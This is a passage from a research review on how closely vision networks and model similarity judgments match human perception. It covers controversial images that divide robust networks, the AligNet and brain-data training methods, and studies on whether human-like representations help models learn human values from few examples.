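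No network predicted people's arrangements of randomly chosen, front-facing computer-generated faces significantly better than any other. When the pairs of faces were chosen to make the networks disagree ("controversial" pairs), four of the six networks predicted people's arrangements better than the other two. When the faces also varied in pose, the difference in performance between the network that inferred the causes of an image and one that reconstructed the same kind of image was more than four times as large on controversial pairs as on random ones.

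The best network depended on the type of face. A network trained to infer the causes of an image did well on computer-generated faces, but a discriminative network trained to identify people from real photographs did best on photorealistic ones. Across all conditions, those two and the object-naming network tied for first, well below the noise ceiling. Networks trained to reconstruct images, which is also a generative task, did worse overall. This weakens any general claim that generative models are more like people, although Guo, Schütt and colleagues caution that they trained only one kind of network for each combination of task and images. A network may have done best on certain faces because it was trained on similar ones.

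### Robust networks set against one another

In Golan and colleagues' experiments, when a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed about an image, people usually agreed with the robust one. When two robust networks disagreed, the image was often unrecognisable. Such images show that both networks are overconfident, but they are poor evidence about the networks' category boundaries, because the networks were not trained to tell objects from non-objects.

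Reznik and colleagues therefore searched for images with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. It turns 128 random numbers and a category into a picture, and can also blend categories. An evolutionary algorithm varied the numbers and the blend of two categories, trying 22 candidates in each round for up to 500 rounds, to maximise

log P₁(a | x) + log P₂(b | x).

This is highest when model 1 is certain of label a and model 2 is certain of label b. The search uses only the models' output probabilities, so it would also work on a commercial model that provides them without giving access to its internals.

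The four networks were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. All were adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 4/255 in L-infinity norm. Reznik and colleagues used eight categories, four animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). For each combination of the six pairs of networks and the 56 ordered pairs of categories, they ran the search eight times and kept the three images with the highest controversiality scores, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

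Sixty people each judged 168 of the images online, with no time limit, and ten people judged each image. They chose between the two labels used in the search and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table compares their answers with each network's on the 504 images created to make that network disagree with another.

| Network | Share of people's answers matched |
|---|---|
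| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6% |

The majority vote of the other nine people matched 85.0% to 86.8% of answers on the same images. The two networks compared on each image choose opposite labels, so every human answer matches exactly one of them. The four figures in the table therefore have to average about 50%, however human-like the networks are as a group, and are not four independent findings that robust networks do no better than chance. All four would be near 50% if the networks were equally close to people or equally far from them.

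None of the four networks matched participants' answers at a rate significantly different from 50%, and none of the six pairs of networks showed a significant preference for one over the other. This is informative because Reznik and colleagues show by simulation that a network could have stood out. They took one network's predictions as the preferences of an average person, added enough randomness to reproduce the real level of agreement among participants, and generated a new set of answers. That network then matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated answers on the images made to target it. The other three would have had to average about 38%.

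### Were the images simply ambiguous?

Images that divide models can also divide people, and a model can't be expected to predict answers that are random. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, made nearly 20,000 digit-like images, many of them designed to split two classifiers, and collected answers from 246 people. More than half of the images drew mixed answers, but this doesn't mean that opinion was evenly divided, because each image got only about six answers and one dissenter was enough to make them mixed. The disagreements were partly due to differences between individuals, since a network tuned to one person's answers predicted that person's choices about 5 percentage points better than a network tuned to the whole group.

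Ambiguous images do not explain the results for robust networks. The other participants' majority vote matched at least 85% of answers, which would not have happened if people had been guessing. When people said they were certain, the majority vote matched about 93% of their answers, while the four networks matched 48.0% to 52.6%. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, the networks matched between 45.3% and 54.5%. Like the earlier network figures, these have to centre on 50%, but they show that robust networks can favour a label that every participant rejects.

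Agreement was slightly higher on a measure that runs from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to answers on which a person or network is confident. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both significantly above zero, while the transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

### Networks that played no part in making the images

Networks that the search did not target give better evidence on the gap between robust networks and people, since nothing forces their agreement towards 50%. On images made to divide the other three networks, each of the original four matched 64.6% to 72.0% of people's answers. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks not used to make any of the images. These matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

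With two options, guessing produces 50% agreement. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, people scored 0.63 with one another and the networks scored 0.35 with people. In raw agreement, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0), and even the best of the 17 networks, at 73.2%, was well below the human figure. The networks agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people, so they do not share a single alternative way of dividing up the images.

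Agreement with people was not significantly related to a network's size, its accuracy on ordinary photographs or its accuracy under attack. The networks varied considerably in robustness, from 38.8% to 61.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. But seventeen networks are too few to rule out a moderate link, since even an estimated correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.5 in either direction.

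The original four networks matched people's judgments much better on images made for other networks than on images made for themselves. Much of what the search finds is therefore specific to the targeted network, as with metamers. Testing a new model only on images made to fool older ones is likely to underestimate how far its judgments can differ from people's.

### Why robustness leaves category boundaries free

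Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs. Suppose a single number describes an image, from 0 for a typical dog to 10 for a typical cat, and people switch from "dog" to "cat" at 5. Training against changes of up to 1 requires a network to answer "dog" up to 1 and "cat" from 9 upwards. One network could switch at 2 and another at 8, and both would be perfectly robust to those changes. They would disagree on everything between 2 and 8, and each would match people on half of that range. A third network that switched at 4 would match people on five-sixths of it.

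The region that training covers is small in practice too. If every pixel value in a standard ImageNet input changes by the full 4/255, the L2 distance from the original is about 6, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Most of the space between a photograph of a lion and one of a race car is therefore outside the region that adversarial training directly affects. A network's boundary must fall somewhere in that space, and the network's design, other training and random starting values can all affect where.

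A larger budget would not solve this, because pixel distance does not track what people see. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that tracks human labels is as hard as the recognition task. For any image x, such a distance would place every image that people label the same as x closer to x than any image they label differently. Anyone who had it could match people's labels on every new image by copying the label of the nearest labeled example.

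These results are therefore compatible with the evidence that robust networks can be used to design small image changes that alter people's judgments. They are also compatible with the finding of Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, that robust networks better predict responses across the human auditory cortex. Both findings require only a partial match with human perception.

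### How far the result extends

All 21 networks were developed to resist the same kind of perturbation, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Other kinds of robustness might bring networks closer to people. In Golan and colleagues' digit experiment, the network trained with an L2 limit predicted people's ratings of controversial images better than the one trained with an L-infinity limit, but the type of limit made almost no difference on small photographs. Reznik and colleagues also did not test generative classifiers, whose patterns of error on other images are unusually close to people's.

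Eight categories form 28 pairs, out of nearly half a million possible pairs among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Sixteen of the 28 combine an animal with a vehicle, so the images provide little evidence about closely related categories, such as two breeds of dog, where people may be unsure. Participants also couldn't answer "neither", and some of the shapes were hard to describe. This is less of a problem for answers that people marked as certain, but a person can be certain that an image looks more like a lion than a ship without thinking it shows a lion.

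Selection also makes the networks look worse than they would on a random sample. Reznik and colleagues chose images on which robust networks disagreed, without selecting for disagreement among people. They excluded close relatives of the four targeted networks from the other 17, but several of the 17 still have similar designs and may share some of the same errors. The 14-point gap therefore applies to images selected to divide networks. How often comparable images occur in ordinary use is unknown, and the four targeted networks label 71% to 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

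## Training models to match human similarity judgments or brain responses

To test directly whether human-like representations lead to human-like judgments, researchers can train a model to match human judgments or brain responses on one measure, then check whether it also agrees more with people on measures not used in training. Improvement on the trained measure alone shows only that the training worked.

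### What affects agreement in existing models

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) first looked for what makes some models agree with people more than others. They used THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of everyday object, and 1.46 million judgments from 5,301 people about which of three images was the odd one out. They paired the two images in each triplet with the most similar model activations and counted the third as the model's choice. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time, and the noise ceiling was about 67%.

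A model's accuracy on ImageNet was almost unrelated to how often it matched people's choices (r = 0.099), and its size did not matter either. Networks with different designs scored about the same if they had the same training objective (the quantity that training tries to improve), while versions of ResNet-50 with different objectives scored quite differently. Training data also mattered, and models trained on captioned images or very large labelled collections could match people best. The results were similar for two other sets of judgments, in which people arranged pictures on a screen with similar objects close together.

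Gokce and Schrimpf, by contrast, found that behavioural alignment kept rising with computation, but they measured which objects a network confuses. Scale seems to hurt alignment on a third kind of judgment, people's ratings of distorted images. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that vision transformers agreed less with these ratings when they were larger or trained for longer.

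More data alone seems unlikely to close the gap on odd-one-out choices. The captioned-image models were trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images, yet they all scored between 60% and 61.5%, even after researchers adjusted their features to fit human choices. VICE, a statistical model fitted directly to people's choices, reached 64%. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that substantial improvement might require adding other kinds of supervision during training.

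### Turning similarities into choices

To train a model on odd-one-out choices, researchers use the softmax formula that Avitan and Golan later used in their simulations, with T set to 1. The probability of picking an image is the exponential of the similarity between the other two, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three pairs. Suppose a model gives a cat and a dog a similarity of 3, and gives each of them a similarity of 1 to a candelabra. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, so the model picks the candelabra with probability 20.1 / 25.5, or about 0.79, and the cat and the dog with probability of about 0.11 each.

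Other triplets have no obvious odd one out. If the similarities are 1.2 for a knife and a table, 1.0 for the knife and a candelabra, and 0.8 for the table and the candelabra, the model picks the candelabra with probability 0.40, the table with 0.33 and the knife with 0.27.

The training penalty for each triplet is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the person's choice. If people pick the candelabra in both examples, the penalty is 0.24 for the first and 0.91 for the second. Training lowers the average penalty by making the pair that people left together more similar and the other two pairs less similar.

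### Reweighting a model's features

The simplest way to use these choices leaves the network unchanged. Researchers multiply its final activations by a matrix W, as in Avitan and Golan's fits, and choose the W that minimizes the average penalty plus an extra penalty for large weights. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that this improved agreement with people on images left out of the fit. It also improved agreement on the two sets of screen arrangements, although the fit had used no judgments from them.

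Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues later applied a similar transform to SigLIP-So400m, a network trained to match images with captions, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). Its odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, and its correlation with people's arrangements rose from 0.23 to 0.72 on one set and from 0.27 to 0.64 on the other.

A transform like this cannot add information that the activations lack, so the network must already have represented much of what people use to judge similarity, but weighted it differently. For example, it might have given too much weight to an object's background and too little to whether the object is alive. Avitan and Golan showed that the flexibility of such transforms makes it harder to identify which model is most human-like.

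The screen arrangements test transfer to a different task with different pictures, but people are still judging how similar everyday objects are. The transform could also make a model worse at other tasks. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out that THINGS triplets contain randomly chosen objects, so people's choices mostly reflect broad categories. A transform that only maximises agreement with those choices can move the representations of all animals closer together and make similar animals harder to tell apart.

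According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), simple transforms of this kind make models worse at other tasks. The gLocal method avoids this with a second objective that keeps images close together if they were close together in the original representation. Models adjusted with gLocal agreed more with people and did as well as before, or slightly better, on other tasks.

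### Fine-tuning on triplets

Fine-tuning changes the network's own weights, so it can alter which features the network extracts as well as how much each one counts. One source of human data for this is NIGHTS, which *Beginning with You* (2025) describes as about 20,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two synthetic variations. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference. If d_c is the network's distance from the reference to the variation people chose, and d_r is its distance to the one they rejected, the penalty is

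max(0, m − (d_r − d_c)),

where m is a margin. With a margin of 0.05 and distances of 0.30 and 0.33, the penalty is 0.02. It reaches zero once the rejected image is at least 0.05 further away than the chosen one, so the network gains nothing from pushing them further apart.

Fine-tuning vision models on judgments like these produced a similarity measure called DreamSim. Sundaram and colleagues (2024) found that the same training made models better at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object, dividing an image into its parts and estimating depth, but worse at classifying natural images. The variations in a NIGHTS triplet differ in details such as layout and pose, which matter for counting and depth. A classifier has to ignore many of those details, which may explain why classification got worse.

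Fine-tuning directly on THINGS worked badly when Muttenthaler and colleagues tried it with many settings on two networks. In almost every case, the network became worse at classifying ImageNet photographs from a single labelled example per category. It also matched human THINGS choices less well than networks trained by the team's own indirect method. The current version of THINGS has 4.7 million judgments but covers only 1,854 images, so a network can learn about those particular images without learning how people judge similarity in general.

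### Using a fitted model to label more images

The indirect method, AligNet, fits a teacher model to human judgments, then uses it to generate judgments about many more images. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who published the work in *Nature* in 2025, used SigLIP-So400m as the teacher and fitted a linear transform to the THINGS data. They trained it on VICE estimates of how likely people were to make each of the three possible choices, rather than on single choices, so the teacher also captured where people are divided.

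They then passed ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs through the adjusted teacher and grouped them into clusters of similar images. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three possible choices.

Finally, they fine-tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. If the teacher's probabilities are t₁, t₂ and t₃ and the student's are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the penalty is

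t₁ log(t₁/q₁) + t₂ log(t₂/q₂) + t₃ log(t₃/q₃).

This measure is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. It is about 0.20 when the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A further penalty on changes to the student's weights helped preserve what it had already learned.

To test the students, the researchers collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, from 473 people. Some triplets showed three different kinds of object, some showed three examples of the same kind, and others showed two of one kind and one of another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model scored a point when it matched the majority.

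A student could improve simply because it copied a stronger network. To check this, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same teacher before it was trained on the THINGS judgments. The table compares the results for two students of the same size, a self-supervised DINOv2 and a ViT-B trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

| Judgments | Student | Before | After copying the original teacher | After AligNet |
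|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | ViT-B | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| THINGS | DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| Levels, three kinds | ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| Levels, three kinds | DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| Levels, one kind | ViT-B | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| Levels, one kind | DINOv2 | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |
| Levels, two of one kind | ViT-B | 88.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| Levels, two of one kind | DINOv2 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

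Copying the original teacher accounts for much of ViT-B's improvement, including about 20 of the 32 points it gained on triplets of three different kinds. DINOv2 got worse when it copied the original teacher, so its gains depended on the human judgments. The control therefore shows that the human judgments contributed, though how much depends on the student.

On three kinds of triplets, both student models matched the majority answer more often than individual people did (61.9%). A model that predicts the typical answer can do this without being more human than people, because a majority vote partly removes the personal quirks and slips in individual answers.

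Triplets in which all three images show the same kind of object are a better test of transfer. THINGS provided only one photograph of each kind, so neither the teacher nor the students had learned from human comparisons of different examples of the same kind. AligNet still improved most students, though the gains were smaller, and most of ViT-B's gain came from copying the original teacher. DINOv1, an earlier self-supervised network, scored 62.9% before and after AligNet training.

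The students also became more likely to be unsure about the same triplets as people. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how evenly a model spread its probabilities over the three choices and correlated this with how long people took to answer. The correlations, which ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 across three kinds of triplets, rose to between 0.48 and 0.51. The training didn't use response times, but it did use estimates of how divided people were, which probably helped.

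### Judgments further from the training data

In another experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for pairs of photographs from the same ImageNet category to which two versions of ViT-B assigned the most different similarity scores. One version had learned from the human-adjusted teacher and the other from the original. Forty-nine people rated 200 pairs for similarity of content. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the scores from the human-adjusted version and at −0.12 with those from the other. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the human-adjusted version represented as more similar.

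This is good evidence that the human judgments changed what the network treats as similar, even within a category. But people were told to ignore superficial features such as colour and style, which the version without human data seemed to rely on. Without that instruction, they might have agreed with that version more.

AligNet had little effect on how well the networks matched human judgments of low-level appearance. The test used BAPPS, a set of human judgments about small image patches with distortions such as blur. Accuracy mostly changed by less than two percentage points, usually for the better, but DINOv1 became significantly worse on one part of the test. A large effect was unlikely because the test followed earlier work in using the networks' early layers, which the training changed less than the later ones.

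Agreement with people on broad categories also appears to have different effects from agreement on visual detail. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that agreement with people's coarse similarity judgments correlated strongly with how easily people could interpret a model, while agreement on fine-grained similarity showed no significant correlation. The reported p-values imply that this comparison covered only six models, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

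The AligNet students also did better on several tasks that do not involve judging similarity. When they had only one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also rose on test sets with unfamiliar subtypes, such as dog breeds missing from the training examples. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models often misclassify, the largest gain was 9.5 percentage points. The photographs are unaltered, so the result does not show that the students would resist adversarial perturbations.

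Most of the benefit with one labelled example came from copying the teacher rather than from the human judgments. Students of the human-adjusted teacher did better than students of the original teacher in 80 of 110 combinations, but the differences were small. Some of the gain also came from the choice of triplets, since students trained on random triplets did consistently worse than those trained on triplets with two images from one cluster.

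A model can match human similarity judgments well without being good at recognition. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a ViT-B from random starting weights on AligNet triplets alone. The model matched people's THINGS choices almost as well as the other student models did. But with one labelled example per category, it classified only about 27% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

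### Training on brain responses

Researchers can also train a network to predict recorded brain activity. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) did this in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, which compared more than 600 models on eight sets of recordings. Some recordings came from electrodes in monkeys, and the others came from human fMRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp) or MEG (sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields).

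They first fitted weighted sums that predicted the brain responses from a network's activations, then froze those weights. With the weights fixed, the network itself had to change to make the predictions more accurate. Batches of brain data alternated with batches of ImageNet photographs, so that the network would not forget how to classify images. The combined penalty was

L = λ₁ × (classification error) + λ₂ × (brain prediction error),

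where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each part.

For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, the average noise-corrected correlation with brain responses rose from 0.529 to 0.535, closing about 1% of the gap to a perfect score. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. ViT-L, a larger version, gained slightly more, from 0.539 to 0.547. Two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S, benefited little.

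The small gains carried over to other recordings. At the main settings, the average gain was 0.011 on new images from the dataset used for training, 0.006 on other datasets of the same type and 0.005 on datasets of a different type, so training on fMRI could help a network predict EEG. More brain data produced larger gains, with no sign of levelling off, except on one noisy EEG dataset.

To test whether the content of the recordings mattered, Gokce and colleagues shuffled them so that each image was paired with the brain response to a different one. This substantially lowered brain scores, even on datasets not used for training. The gains therefore depend on the correct pairing, not just on adding a second task. But training on shuffled responses seems to have damaged the networks' representations, so this comparison overstates how useful the real recordings are. The network before training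 is a fairer baseline, and the gain over it is 0.006.

Changing only the prediction method, not the network, had an effect at least as large. A method that shares part of its calculation across people raised the average score on six datasets from 0.516 to 0.527. The two effects were averaged over different datasets, so they are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that a brain score can rise this much without the network becoming much more like a brain.

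All eight benchmarks in this study measure brain responses, so the study does not show whether the networks' judgments became more human. Dapello and colleagues (2022) had tested this in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* by fine-tuning networks on recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques while preserving object recognition accuracy. Networks that became more similar to IT also made errors more like people's and became more robust to adversarial perturbations. The improvements extended to images with different statistics, but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings.

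This is the most direct evidence that making a network more like the brain can make its judgments more human. It also suggests that the benefit is local and may not extend to untested objects, where users would most want the resemblance to predict good judgment.

Fitting a model to a person's brain responses does not by itself capture that person's judgments well. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) compared the similarities implied by predicted brain responses with eight people's own judgments about 100 images. The average correlation was 0.192. Fine-tuning the brain models with DreamSim raised it to 0.287, and using a version of DreamSim adapted to each person raised it to 0.377. In this case, behavioural data added information that the brain models lacked, but the models were tested on the same general kind of judgment they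 had been fine-tuned on.

### Changing the objective without human judgments

Some changes to training improve agreement with people without using human similarity judgments or brain recordings. In ordinary training, the error in a network's final output determines how every earlier stage changes. Neuroscientists generally think the brain does not learn this way. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) gave each of three stages, corresponding to the visual areas V1, V2 and V4, its own objective, so no error signals passed between stages.

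The network trained on eight-frame artificial videos, made by gradually moving and zooming within still photographs and varying their brightness. Each stage scales its responses to a length of 1 and averages them over several frames. The average of two identical responses has length 1, while the average of two responses at right angles has length 0.71. Rewarding long averages therefore encourages each stage to respond consistently as the view changes.

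A stage could achieve this by giving the same response to everything, so it also has to respond differently to different videos. To encourage this, Yerxa and colleagues placed the averages for many videos in a matrix and maximised its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For two averages of length 1, the norm is 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. Later stages averaged over larger areas and longer periods, so their responses had to stay stable under larger changes.

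The resulting network predicted the responses of neurons in V1, V2 and V4 better than a network of the same basic design trained on ImageNet labels, and about as well as an adversarially trained one. Predictions became slightly worse in all three areas when Yerxa and colleagues let error signals pass between stages or used an objective only at the last stage.

To test behaviour, they trained a classifier on the output of the V2-like stage. It was less accurate than the ordinary network on ImageNet but more accurate on distorted images. On those images, its choices and errors were also more like people's than the ordinary and adversarially trained networks' were. Part of the gain in error consistency (κ) may come from its higher accuracy, since a gap in accuracy between a model and people limits how high κ can be. Classifiers built on the V1-like and V4-like stages agreed less with people,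 so agreement did not keep rising with each added stage.

Another way to change the objective is to train models to generate images. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, used text-to-image models to classify pictures. One method adds noise to a picture, has the model remove it using a caption such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the label whose caption gives the best result. Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, and generative classifiers made errors more like people's than earlier models did. The study compared existing models that also differed from ordinary classifiers in size and training data, so it cannot show that the generative objective caused these results.

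Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, isolated the effect of the labels more carefully. They trained networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs and changed only the labels, replacing the usual 1,000 categories with between 2 and 64 broad classes. To make the classes, they found the directions along which an existing network's activations for the photographs varied most. Splitting the photographs in half along one direction gives two classes, adding a second direction gives four, and adding a third gives eight.

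A network trained on just eight classes could match the high-level visual cortex of people and monkeys at least as well as one trained on 1,000 categories. It matched people's similarity judgments on THINGS much better than the 1,000-category network did, and better than any existing model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. The advantage on similarity judgments also appeared with ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Networks that learned broad classes from only 10,000 photographs matched people better than the 1,000-category network trained on about a million.

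The choice of broad classes matters, not just their number. When Mehta and Bonner made the classes from raw pixel values, which mainly separate images by properties such as brightness and contrast, the networks matched high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network did. Reducing the 1,000-category network's activations to their main directions of variation did not reproduce the result either, so training on broad classes must change the representation in a way that discarding detail does not.

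Networks trained on EcoSet match human similarity judgments less well than those trained on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues attributed this to EcoSet having fewer categories, but Mehta and Bonner kept the photographs the same and found that far fewer categories could improve agreement. The difference between EcoSet and ImageNet may therefore depend more on which photographs and categories they contain than on the number of categories.

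The broad classes also contain some information from people, even though nobody collected similarity judgments to make them. The most successful classes came from CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote. Mehta and Bonner also defined eight classes by hand from three distinctions known to matter in human vision: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes matched THINGS judgments better than the 1,000-category network did, but not as well as the network trained on eight classes from CLIP.

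THINGS mostly tests the broad distinctions that networks learn from such labels. The networks could do well on it and still disagree with people about two breeds of dog, make different mistakes on distorted images, or ignore different changes to a photograph.

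## Learning human values, and the cost of sharing human errors

People who want AI systems to judge as humans do usually care about questions of value, such as whether it is wrong to leave a taxi without paying, as well as questions of fact. Whether a photograph shows a cat is a question of fact because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

The main argument that human-like representations help with learning values is that they should lead an AI to generalise from a few examples as people do. Nobody can label every possible action as acceptable or not, so a learner has to extend a few labels to new cases. If it does this by similarity, the labels it assigns depend on which actions it treats as similar. Suppose someone tells a household robot that taking a neighbour's bicycle is wrong. A robot that groups actions as people do will also leave the neighbour's car alone, but one that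 groups them by the object involved may instead learn to avoid bicycles.

### How similarity speeds up learning

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) turned this argument into a calculation in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. In their model, a teacher can see a new object and a learner cannot. Both know the same older objects, and the teacher describes the new one only by comparisons, such as "it is more like the dog than the chair". Each comparison carries one bit of information. The learner interprets it using its own sense of similarity, so if teacher and learner disagree on a share m of comparisons, each comparison misleads the learner with probability m.

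This is the same as sending messages through a channel that randomly flips some of the bits. The useful information in each comparison is

C = 1 + m log₂ m + (1 − m) log₂(1 − m),

and the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/C. A learner that disagrees with the teacher on 10% of comparisons needs about 1.9 times as many as one that never disagrees. At 30% it needs about 8.4 times as many, and at 50% no number is enough, because the answers tell it nothing. Beyond 50%, learning gets easier again. A learner that knows 90% of the comparisons are reversed for it can reverse them back and do as well as one that disagrees on 10%. Ordinary labels can be converted into comparisons of this kind, so the theory predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning from few labels at a middling level of agreement.

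To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how well the similarities between images in 491 vision models trained on ImageNet matched more than 425,000 human judgments of six sets of images. They then gave each model between 1 and 80 labelled examples per category from a different collection of photographs. The models closest to people learned best, and those furthest from people did better than those in the middle. The pattern was similar on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. By one measure of alignment, the five most human-like models got 59.9% right, the five nearest the average 10.3%, and the five least human-like 30.9%.

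The results match the theory less closely than they seem to. In the theory, the low point is at 50% agreement, but the test measured each model's distance from the average model, which need not be at 50%. Related models also tended to cluster. All the models in the BEiT family of transformers had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so part of the left side of the U may reflect a few designs rather than a general law. The calculation also treats disagreements as random, but a learner that groups actions by object would make systematic errors.

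Alignment predicted about 20% of the variance in how well models learned from one example per category. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which looked least like the images used to measure alignment. If the benefit fades between photographs and digits, there is little reason to expect that a model that judges the similarity of photographs as people do will also do so for moral questions.

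Changing which images a model treats as similar gives some support for a causal link. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that after AligNet training, DINOv2's accuracy with one labelled example per category rose 2.7-fold on a set of pet photographs. However, copying a stronger network accounted for most gains of this kind.

### Whether models extend labels as people do

A model can learn quickly from a few labels without extending them as a person would. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether models extend labels as people do. Ninety-one people sorted 120 photographs, each shown once, between two dinosaurs with different tastes in gifts, and found out after each choice whether they were right. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related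 the pictured object was. Another 82 people learned which of two photographs would earn them more points.

For each of 86 pretrained models, the researchers trained a simple learner on the model's representations of the photographs a participant had already seen, together with the feedback, to predict the participant's next choice. All but one of the models predicted choices better than chance, and versions of CLIP did best. Models that more closely matched people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS also tended to predict participants' choices better (a correlation of 0.54), but the hidden rules came from those same odd-one-out judgments. With an independent set of similarity judgments, the correlation was 0.35.

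Models adjusted to be more human-like did not consistently predict people's choices better. Demircan and colleagues tested three such adjustments, the neural harmonizer, DreamSim and gLocal. The harmonizer and gLocal made models more accurate at the tasks on average, but improved the match with people only in some cases, and DreamSim made the match worse. So even with photographs of everyday objects, closer agreement on one kind of judgment did not reliably change how a model extended new labels.

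People don't always generalize by similarity. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), 480 people learned categories from machine teachers. When each category formed a column, participants often ignored the nearest labelled example and followed some other pattern, such as a tiling. Values may involve many rules that don't depend on similarity. For example, a person who believes promises are binding can apply that belief to a promise unlike any they have met before.

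### Learning values from descriptions of actions

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) applied the argument to moral judgment. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper." Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty and compassion. The score the learner had to discover for each action was the average of 20 ratings.

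The learner could not change its representations. It received a fixed table of similarities between the actions, from one of 20 language models, and used kernel regression to predict an action's score from the scores of similar actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten available actions and received a noisy version of the human score. Learning used only 25 of the actions. The researchers then stopped the learning and had the learner choose among the other 25. They recorded the average score of its choices and how often it chose an action that people had rated below 50.

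Among the new actions, learners with more human-like similarities chose more moral ones (correlation 0.63) and fewer immoral ones (−0.69). The correlation with the average score was positive for nine of the ten scales, ranging from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. The exception was difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suspect depends too much on the individual. When they gradually shifted each language model's similarities towards the human ones, the learner's performance improved for every model. This is better evidence of causation than the correlations, because nothing else about the learner changed.

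Results during learning were less clear. For morality, learners with more human-like similarities earned higher scores but took slightly more actions rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues report that these actions were mostly rated just below 50, and that these learners took far fewer seriously bad actions. A control experiment based similarity on the descriptions' length in characters. On new actions, a learner using these length-based similarities chose immoral actions 438 times in 1,000, compared with 18 for a learner using human similarities.

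The reported significance overstates the evidence. There were only 20 sources of similarities, so correlations as small as 0.13 could be called highly significant only if repeated runs of each model were treated as separate observations. Similarities from the best source had a correlation of just 0.40 with people's. People may also have used morality when judging how similar two actions were, in which case their similarity judgments already reflected some of the moral judgments being learned.

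The representations in these experiments represent written descriptions of actions, not images. The results support the general argument about similarity and learning, but the experiments do not test whether a vision model that ignores the same changes as a person would learn human values more easily.

The effect was also much weaker in current-style chat models, whose training had already taught them most of what the test measured. When nine of them chose actions directly from the text, most averaged fewer than one immoral action per run. The correlation between how human-like a model's similarities were and its average score was only 0.10.

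### Where value training fails to carry over

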